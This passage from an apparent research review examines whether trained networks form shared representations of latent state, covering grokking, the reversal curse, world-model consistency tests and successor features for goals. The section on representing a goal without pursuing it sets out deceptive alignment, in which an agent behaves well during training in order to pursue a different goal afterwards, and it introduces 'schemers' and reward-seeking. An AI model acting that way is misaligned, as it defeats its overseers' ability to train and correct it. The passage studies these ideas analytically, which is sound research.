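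Later work suggests that the number of training processes, K, has two thresholds. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K random processes, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Below the first threshold, the mechanism for memorising the processes forms before the best general one. Above it, the general mechanism forms first, after a time that doesn't depend on K. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. The length of this general phase grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the second threshold, so halving that distance makes the phase about four times as long. Beyond the second threshold, the network keeps the general solution indefinitely, apparently because it can't encode and retrieve the individual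 processes reliably.

Simplified models that can be analysed mathematically behave similarly. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the model learns the general solution first if diversity is above a threshold. It keeps that solution for longer when diversity is higher, but eventually shifts to a specialised one. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new problems rises during training when diversity is low and falls steadily when it is high.

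A network can generalise without having a shared state. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, the *memorising* network builds a compact encoding of which process it is seeing and uses it in later layers. The general network looks back for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts whatever followed them. High diversity led the network away from explicitly encoding the latent state, at least in this case. The city network can't use this method because it can't look back at its training data.

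### Grokking

In these experiments, long training can turn a general solution into a memorised one. *Grokking* is the opposite change, from a memorised solution to a general one, late in training. The usual example is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, which has 12,769 possible sums. A network trained on some of them soon gets all its training sums right while failing on the rest. Much later, with no new data, it starts to get the rest right too.

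The difference probably comes from the training error. In the regression experiments, memorising fits the training data better than the general rule does. In clock addition, both fit perfectly, so some other factor must determine which one the model learns.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the deciding factor is how large the weights need to be. They call a mechanism inside a network a circuit, and a circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A circuit that implements the general rule needs weights of the same size however many sums the training set contains, while a memorising circuit needs larger weights with almost every new sum. So there must be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, which corresponds to the break-even point between a map and a table. Above that size,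 weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit. The change comes late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues compared how large a network's weights must be when it memorises and when it uses the general rule. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the general rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the networks using the general rule did not.

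They also predicted that a network that had already learned the general rule would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough subset of the same sums. Nobody had reported this effect before. They then observed it and named it "ungrokking". Accuracy on the other sums fell sharply to almost zero once the subset was below a certain size, and that size was the same at every strength of weight decay. A general solution can therefore disappear when later training data is too narrow, even if none of that data contradicts it.

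Near the critical size, the memorising circuit and the generalising circuit can coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. In at least six of them, accuracy clearly rose late in training but only to a middling level, 83% in one case. A set of 1,500 sums contains each of the 113 numbers about 27 times, so the network needs a few dozen views of each number before the general rule becomes more efficient than memorising.

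The main weakness of this account is its reliance on weight decay, because grokking sometimes happens without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Their explanation also needs a clear gap between an efficient solution that is learned slowly and an inefficient one that is learned quickly. They do not expect such a gap in realistic settings, where many circuits contribute to good performance. Grokking does occur outside arithmetic, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites examples in image recognition.

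### Speed as well as cost

The resources needed to memorise do not explain why some networks never memorise at all. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) trained transformers of many sizes on clock division and found that small ones generalised immediately, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the training answers. They explain this by whether a network learns the division rule faster than it memorises answers. To compare the two, they measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise the same number of random answers.

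The time needed to memorise depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. It was about 12e^(11.1f) passes through the data, so filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes and filling half takes about 3,100. Small networks therefore memorise so slowly that they find the rule first. Larger networks memorise faster, and the delay typical of grokking appears at roughly the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

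Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that no size of network would consistently memorise first on clocks with more than about 168 hours. On clocks with 197 and 199 hours, none of the sizes they tested memorised first in all ten runs. But more data may not always speed up learning of the rule, since *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports a "sweet spot" in dataset size.

The speed at which a solution is learned and its complexity can both matter, because speed determines which solution appears first and complexity helps determine which one lasts. A pure description-length argument compares only finished solutions, so it can't account for the effect of speed. But in both accounts a larger and more varied dataset works against memorising, because it makes a memorised solution slower to learn and more complex.

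### Biographies in several wordings

A network can learn a general rule for regression or clock arithmetic, but it has to memorise a person's birthplace because that doesn't follow from any rule. The question is then whether it stores the fact in a form that other tasks can use.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer, in six sentences. They trained a language model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The table gives its average accuracy.

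| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

When each person had only one biography, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered few questions correctly. Neither using a larger model nor training for more than a thousand passes through the data helped. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

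Probes showed why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a nearly linear probe could not identify a person's employer until the word just before the employer appeared. The model seems to have learned that someone born on a certain date who studied at a certain university works for a certain company, without linking the company to the person's name. A question that gives only the name is therefore not enough to retrieve the employer. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

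Changing the order helped more than changing the wording, probably because it breaks the link between each fact and the text before it. Only the name then reliably predicts the fact. The model ends up with something like a shared state for each person, which it can use both to continue a biography and to answer a question.

A model can learn to answer questions about people who have only one biography each if its training data includes several biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the extra data had to be similar in form to the original biographies.

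Mixing questions into the original training also worked. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this for half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6% with only one biography each. As with Park's Atlantis cities, fine-tuning was a poor substitute for varied data during the original training.

### Facts that work in one direction

Rewording a fact does not help if every version leaves out the same view. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description first, the model could produce the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding training examples that stated other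 facts in both orders did not help.

Real facts show a similar imbalance. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. The model can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts.

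*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer that training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing view by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

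A model that answers questions in both directions may still encode the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden words, which sometimes requires them to predict the name from the description. Models trained with two versions of this method answered 86.4% and 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly. When training never hid the name, accuracy was zero.

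Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. In *MetaOthello*, by contrast, a single rotation converted the encoding of one version of the game into that of the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, although they can't rule out a nonlinear connection. This looks like a per-task state, because the new view gave the model the right answers without producing a single encoding of the fact.

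### Naming a city from its distances

Language models do better when scattered evidence points to something they already know. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places, including Paris, that were given names such as "City 50337". No single example identified a place. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not copy the location of a neighbour.

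After about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning. When asked to choose between a typical local food and foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. Park's network failed to make this kind of transfer with Atlantis.

One likely reason is that the model already had a representation of Paris. It only had to connect a new name to that representation, whereas Park's network had to create new representations that fitted its map. The training data also included directions, and this second kind of view may have helped. We cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right, and Treutlein and colleagues could not examine the model's activations.

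In another task, the model saw the results of individual coin flips and had to work out how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities that each fine-tuned model gave to these two options were enough to identify which bias it had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate examples.

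The models could also invert simple functions after training only on inputs followed by outputs, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could already invert functions, a skill that does not help with an arbitrary pairing of a name and a description. The models performed poorly when the latent state was more complex, such as an unnamed mixture of two functions.

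Later work extended the result from facts about the world to facts about the model itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which models fine-tuned to always take the risky option could sometimes report that they were risky.

### Views per item and number of items

The total amount of data is a poor predictor of which solution a network will learn. In the main regression experiment, every network trained on 128 million sequences. More training made the network memorise when those sequences covered 1,024 problems (125,000 sequences each), but generalise when they covered 32,768 (about 3,900 each). The celebrity biographies also show the value of more items, since they changed how the model stored facts about everyone else.

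But the model still has to learn the state of a particular item from views of that item. If it has seen a coin only once, training on other coins can't reveal that coin's bias. Further views also have to add new information, which thirty paraphrases of a fact in the same direction did not. A large language model may therefore have a rich shared encoding of Paris, which its training text describes in many ways, yet be able to name a celebrity's mother without being able to name the celebrity when given the mother.

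## Accurate answers without one consistent state

The reversal curse is easy to notice because a model fails as soon as someone asks the question in the other direction. Other gaps are harder to find, because a network can perform its usual task almost perfectly, and a probe can recover the right state from its activations, even when no single state of the environment fits all of its answers.

### Same place, same options

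*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of a generative model for environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such an environment, the state determines which moves can legally follow. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories (lists of moves so far) that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the continuations it allows differ in at least one case when two histories lead to different states.

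Suppose a car starts in the southwest corner of a grid with five intersections in each row and column. Going north and then east takes it to the same intersection as going east and then north. From there it can go at most three more blocks east. If a model allows "east, east, east" after the first route but not after the second, it fails the compression test, because no single location fits both answers.

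Now suppose the car goes north, east and east again, which takes it one block further. All four directions are legal at both intersections, and so is "east, east". But "east, east, east" is legal only from the first intersection, because from the second it would take the car off the grid. A model that treats the two intersections as the same place fails the distinction test, even if it predicts only legal next turns at both.

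Checking only the next turn is therefore a weak test. On a grid of 100 by 100 intersections, a model that always predicted "north" would choose a legal turn at 99% of them. Vafa and colleagues describe a similar case in a version of Connect Four where players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it encodes nothing about the board. They prove that a model with perfect next-move predictions after every history must allow exactly the right sequences of later moves, but a nearly perfect model can be far from doing so.

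### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on a real map, using training data built from taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gives a starting point and a destination, then a compass direction for each step. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitated traffic, and a third on random walks.

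The networks produced valid routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. The table shows the other test results. Some continuations are possible from one state but not from another. The distinction score is the share of these that the network allows after a history leading to the first state and rejects after a history leading to the second. The last column gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced 10% of the network's turns with random legal ones.

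| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The probe and compression test results for the third network can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. A probe only requires the activations to have something in common across all the histories that lead to the same intersection. The activations may also contain details of how the car got there, which don't change the probe's output but do affect the network's later predictions.

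The compression test is also very strict. A pair of histories fails if, in any of 30 sampled routes, the network allows a turn after one history but not after the other. If each route had 50 turns, inconsistency about one turn in 2,000 would fail about half of the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the third network scored 100%. A low score shows that the network is inconsistent, but not how often.

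Vafa and colleagues therefore also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. Their method kept every intersection in its true position, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting maps had streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers to cross other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added them to correct routes at the third network's error rate. Those routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just random.

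The inconsistency matters in practice when a network has to take a detour. Replacing only 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the first network and from 96% to 52% for the second, although a valid route to the destination always remained. Despite its middling compression score, the third network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns, and 74% when they replaced three quarters.

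Variety probably mattered more than quantity, although the third network also trained on the most data. The second network was the same size as the third and trained on more than ten times as many routes as the first, yet did no better than the first. Shortest routes include almost no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so they are a narrow set of views of the street map. Random walks include examples of what happens after both good and bad turns.

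### Random games and championship games

Othello shows a similar contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from the original Othello-GPT experiments, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. The first scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction, while the second scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the second's.

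The smaller number of championship games may explain part of this difference, but some apparent failures may also be good predictions. Strong players rarely choose certain legal moves, and Karvonen's chess experiments suggest that earlier moves give some information about the players' skill. Two histories that lead to the same board can therefore justify different predictions. Similarly, in the second taxi data set, the route so far gives some information about the simulated traffic. The tests assume that the board, or the car's location and destination, is the whole latent state, which is not quite true of such data.

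Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements possible. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

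### Fine-tuning on a hundred examples

A network might be consistent in its original task without using the state for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore test which state a network relies on when it learns a new task from little data. They apply this test to Othello.

1. Give each board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each labelled according to the board it leads to.
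3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. The test doesn't depend on how the network encodes the board, so it works whether the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" or as black and white.

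After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning Othello had not given the network a tendency to generalise by board. The researchers also tested a much simpler environment, in which an agent moves left or right along a line of up to five positions. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the same two measures, while a recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92.

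Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for separating different Othello boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. Next-token training directly rewards separating boards with different legal moves. But the network can't be ignoring all other differences, because two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different moves later, and its top prediction is legal 99.9% of the time.

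Random labels may also be an unfair test. A network that encodes each square separately would tend to give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score for separating boards even if its encoding were perfect. Pretraining helped with more natural tasks. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer pretrained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining.

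Failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the original network did not represent the state, either. Park's network had a usable map of its original cities, but fine-tuning it on distances did not add new cities to that map.

### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, these positions follow from a state consisting of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

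They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. After training on the forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on a larger set of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The search found the correct law every time when they used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state.

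Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. Such strange formulas may only describe noise in poor predictions, so the safer conclusion is that the network did not learn to compute force from the examples it had. Three language models from 2025 also did badly when given a planet's positions and a few values of the force, although the prompt did not say what the values represented.

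Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own arbitrary token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. A linear probe recovered position from the network's encodings of these tokens with an R² of only 0.86, and fine detail was missing. Calculating gravity requires accurate distances. In a simpler experiment, when Liu and colleagues doubled the number of intervals, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

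They then trained networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to earlier positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. When the networks could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When they could use only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The 100-position representation resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while the two-position representation resembles Newton's explanation of them by forces. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy did not favour Newton's variables.

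A network without the expected state may therefore have a different compact state that suits its task better. However, Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by giving every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data the sun's mass varies, and it cannot be worked out from two positions alone. Their evidence for both kinds of network also comes from probes, not from fine-tuning on new tasks.

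### Partial states

A network can fail these tests and still encode some of the state. The taxi network trained on shortest routes encodes its location well enough for a probe to find the right intersection 91% of the time. Its errors could come mainly from a poor record of which streets leave each intersection, in which case it would have a fairly good state but a poor model of how the state changes. Such a network could still share its encoding of location between tasks, although the consistency tests do not measure this.

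Some distinctions between states also affect next-step accuracy far more than others. In the middle of a large grid, a network that mistakes one intersection for its neighbour can still predict the legal turns correctly until the car nears the edge, so training puts little pressure on it to tell them apart. There is still some pressure, since the small transformers that learned hidden Markov models did separate states with identical next-token predictions. One remedy is to make the distinctions matter sooner by training the network to predict several tokens instead of one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) combines this with a method that ties the predictions to the correct hidden states, so that the states change more consistently from step to step.

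### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues claim more broadly that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are entangled as well as fractured. In an entangled representation, features that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background. Ideally, the representation would be "unified" and "factored", meaning the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

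Their evidence comes from networks that take the position of a pixel and output its colour. One picture therefore shows a network's entire output, and each neuron's activity can also be shown as a picture. The evolved skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network, then used gradient descent to train another network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

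In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only in the output, and changing any single weight distorts the picture. These features might have been spread across many neurons, so the researchers also looked at combinations of neurons, but they found that the disorder remained.

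Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the network to the finished picture from the start, and the network learned the two sides separately.

The result is evidence against a strong general preference for short solutions, because one description could have covered both sides of the skull. But large models learn from many related examples. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained to draw many skulls might represent symmetry only once, and they suggest testing this in future work. They doubt that more data would solve the whole problem, because examples will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge.

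Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. GPT-4 got both sums right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can stop making such errors while remaining fractured inside. They also cite the many local rules in Othello-GPT, although those rules could all be updating one shared representation of the board.

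### Attempts to repair fractured networks

A later paper, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions to the Picbreeder task, but only within a narrow range of network depths and numbers of connections.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when this was hard to do. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular activations. The method also sped up grokking in a transformer learning division modulo 97. With the best version, the transformer typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems as it did with weight decay alone. This is some evidence that regular representations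 help networks generalise, at least in small mathematical tasks.

Unified representations may also help networks learn new things without losing old ones. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to compute |x|, the absolute value of a number, so that changing a single weight changed the slope on both sides of zero. When repeatedly fine-tuned to a slightly different slope and back, using only positive numbers, these networks stayed much more accurate on negative numbers than conventionally trained ones did. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage when fine-tuned on part of a picture. The advantage depended on changes that suited the existing representation, and too large a change of slope could break the symmetry.

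Transformers trained to predict sequences show signs of favouring separate encodings over entangled ones. Shai and colleagues found that transformers encoded five independent processes separately, and they also trained networks on processes that could not be fully separated. Early in training, these networks still used separate encodings, although this made their predictions worse, and only later added the dimensions needed to represent the connections. This bias appeared with ordinary next-token training and no weight decay. The skull networks had a different architecture and learned only one picture, so their disorder may not be typical of gradient descent.

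## Whether the argument carries over from states to goals

The arguments so far concern facts about an environment, such as where a city is or which discs are on a board. A system trained to act also has to favour some outcomes over others. If varied training leads a network to encode the facts once and use them for every task, it might do the same with its goal. Whether we should expect this depends on the kind of goal.

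### Stated goals, fixed goals and graders' standards

A delivery robot in an office building might learn from rewards, so that training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Each delivery might come with an instruction such as "take this to room 12", which is a *stated goal*. The goal appears in the input, so it is not part of the latent state, and it changes openly from one delivery to the next. It plays the same role as the question in Park's city experiment. The latent state is the building's layout, and the earlier arguments apply directly because one map can serve every destination.

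Now suppose that the robot has a *fixed goal*: its only job is to return to its charging station. The robot doesn't need to represent this goal, because no task ever requires different behaviour in the same place. It can learn which way to turn in each corridor instead. Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem suggests the same conclusion, since a memory only has to preserve distinctions that affect some decision. Representing the goal could still save space if the robot worked in thousands of buildings, because a general method for finding charging stations is shorter than a list of turns for each building. That saving would come from the variety of buildings, since the goal is the same in all of them.

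Finally, suppose that one person scores every delivery, adding points for speed and deducting them for spills and noise. The robot never sees this *grader's standard*, but the standard determines which behaviour is right in every task, as a latent state does. Each reward reveals part of it. The score for a bowl of soup shows how much spills matter, and the score for a delivery during a meeting shows how much noise matters. The standard never changes during training. The positions of Park's cities didn't change either, but the network had to store them because different questions depended on different parts of the map.

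The argument from pooling examples therefore carries over to the grader's standard, since what the robot learns about spills from soup also helps it carry paint. The condition about task diversity carries over too, because if the fastest deliveries are always the quietest, the robot can't tell from the rewards whether speed or quiet earned the points. The main weakness of the comparison is that Park's network had to output facts about the map, whereas the robot never has to predict its score. It can learn the standard as a habit of carrying everything carefully, without representing the grader at all.

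### Representing a goal without pursuing it

A system can also represent a goal that it does not have. Karvonen's chess network encoded the skill of the players whose moves it predicted, but this was a fact about the players, not something the network was trying to achieve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) draws a similar distinction for the objective that training rewards. Training may *internalise* the objective by changing the system's own goal until the two match, or the system may only *model* the objective as a fact about its situation while having a different goal.

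In their toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B in as many of five rounds as possible. Training ends after two rounds, and any visit to B before then changes the agent's goal to A. An agent that knows all this can reach B three times by going to A for the first two rounds, but only once by going straight to B. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemer" for a system that seeks good scores in training as a way to gain power later.

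A system that scores well might therefore value what the standard rewards, such as intact parcels. It might instead value the score itself and choose actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades it, which is called *reward-seeking*. Or it might follow the standard to protect some unrelated goal. Editing the system's encoding of the standard could change its actions in all three cases, so an edit can show that the system uses the encoding but not which of these motives it has.

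### One representation for many goals

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows exactly how one representation can serve all stated goals. Let φ be a list of features of a single step, such as whether the agent gets food and whether it gets water. Let w be a list of weights for how much each feature is worth. The reward for the step is then φ·w, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

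The value of an action, Q, is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ. Since w is the same at every step, it can be taken out of the sum:

Q = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ·w.

The list ψ contains the *successor features*, which are the discounted amounts of food and water that the agent can expect from a particular way of behaving. They contain no information about which of the two is desirable. When the goal changes, only w has to change.

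For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of the left-hand column of a three-by-three grid. Food is one step away, in the top left corner, and water is three steps away, in the bottom right. The agent can collect each once, and γ is 0.9. If it goes for the food first, it reaches the water on the fifth step, so the water counts for 0.9⁴, or 0.656. If it goes for the water first, it reaches the water on the third step and the food on the seventh.

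| Route | ψ for food | ψ for water | Value if each is worth 1 | Value if water is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, then water | 1 | 0.656 | 1.66 | 4.28 |
| Water, then food | 0.531 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 4.58 |

A thirsty agent can see from the same stored numbers that it should now go for the water first, without any new learning.

However, ψ describes particular routes, and a new goal may call for a different one. Suppose the food has gone bad and is worth −1, while water is worth 1. The two routes are now worth −0.34 and 0.28, and neither is ideal because the agent eats the food on both. Barreto and colleagues solve this by having the agent choose, at each step, the action that looks best under any of the stored routes. Once the agent has drunk the water, going straight to the food is worth −0.73, while waiting one step first is worth −0.66. The agent therefore waits, and keeps waiting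 for the same reason, so it earns 0.81, the best possible result. They prove that this method does at least as well as the best stored route, minus at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if the stored values are off by up to ε.

The example also shows that a shared representation with a separate goal is worth having when goals vary, but not when the goal is fixed. There are up to 36 situations (nine squares, with food and water each present or gone) and five actions, including waiting, so a table of values for one goal needs 180 numbers. Successor features for two routes need 720, plus two weights for each goal. A hundred goals therefore take 920 numbers with successor features and 18,000 with separate tables. A single goal takes 722 with successor features, 180 with a table, and only 36 entries with habits, stored as a list of the best action in each situation.

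Barreto and colleagues built this separation into their agents, so their work shows that it is possible and useful, but not that ordinary training produces it. The benefit also depends on goals sharing features. Any set of rewards fits the formula if each goal has its own feature, but then the goals share no features.

### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

A goal is hard to work out from behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamp light will behave identically. The rewards contain more information, because a reward that arrives ten seconds after the press must come from the lamp.

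Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a more general result in 1999, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) discuss in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. *Reward shaping* adds γΥ(next state) − Υ(current state) to the reward for every step, where Υ can be any number chosen for each state. This never changes which behaviour is best.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Υ is 10 in one room and 0 everywhere else. Entering the room adds 9 to the agent's reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two cancel. If the agent stays forever, it loses 1 on every step, and the discounted losses also add up to 9. The agent therefore behaves as if the bonus did not exist, even though its rewards seem to show a strong preference for the room.

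Cao and colleagues study agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Their behaviour reveals more about the reward than a perfect agent's would, because the odds between two actions show how much better one is than the other. But it still doesn't determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, and the agent's choices supply only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. With nine states and four actions, that is 27 numbers out of 36. The missing nine correspond to how much the agent values being in each state. An observer can pick any values for these and find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

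### What a second environment reveals

The missing information is whether an agent likes an action for itself or for where it leads. Suppose an agent goes through the left of two doors 88% of the time. It may prefer the left door itself or the room behind it. If we swap the rooms and the agent then chooses the left door only 27% of the time, we can tell the two preferences apart.

Let d be the advantage of the left door and m the advantage of the room that was originally behind it, measured so that an advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The first set of choices gives d + m = 2 and the second gives d − m = −1. So d is 0.5 and m is 1.5, and the agent cares mostly about the room. (This assumes that the agent stays in the room it enters, so that swapping the rooms doesn't change what they are worth.)

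Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two environments differ enough in where actions lead, an agent's behaviour in both determines the reward, except for a constant added everywhere. Two different discount rates can also be enough, because a less patient agent gives less weight to where an action leads.

Inferring a reward from behaviour in several environments is like learning a map from several kinds of question. The reward is the latent state, and the behaviour in each environment is a partial view of it. The environments must differ enough, which is a form of task diversity. This matters in practice because when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the observed choices become large errors in the inferred reward.

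The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's state and action. In the shaping example, the bonus depends on which room the agent enters, not which door it uses, so swapping rooms would not expose it. Changing the discount rate would, because the gains and losses would no longer cancel.

The theorem also concerns what an observer can infer, so it does not show that the agent contains a representation of its reward. An observer could find a reward that fits a set of habits, but habits that suit one environment may make no sense in another, and then no single reward will explain the agent's behaviour in both. The theorem allows for this and suggests a behavioural test of whether a system has one consistent goal, much as Vafa and colleagues tested whether one state fitted all of a network's answers.

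### Pointing to a goal instead of storing it twice

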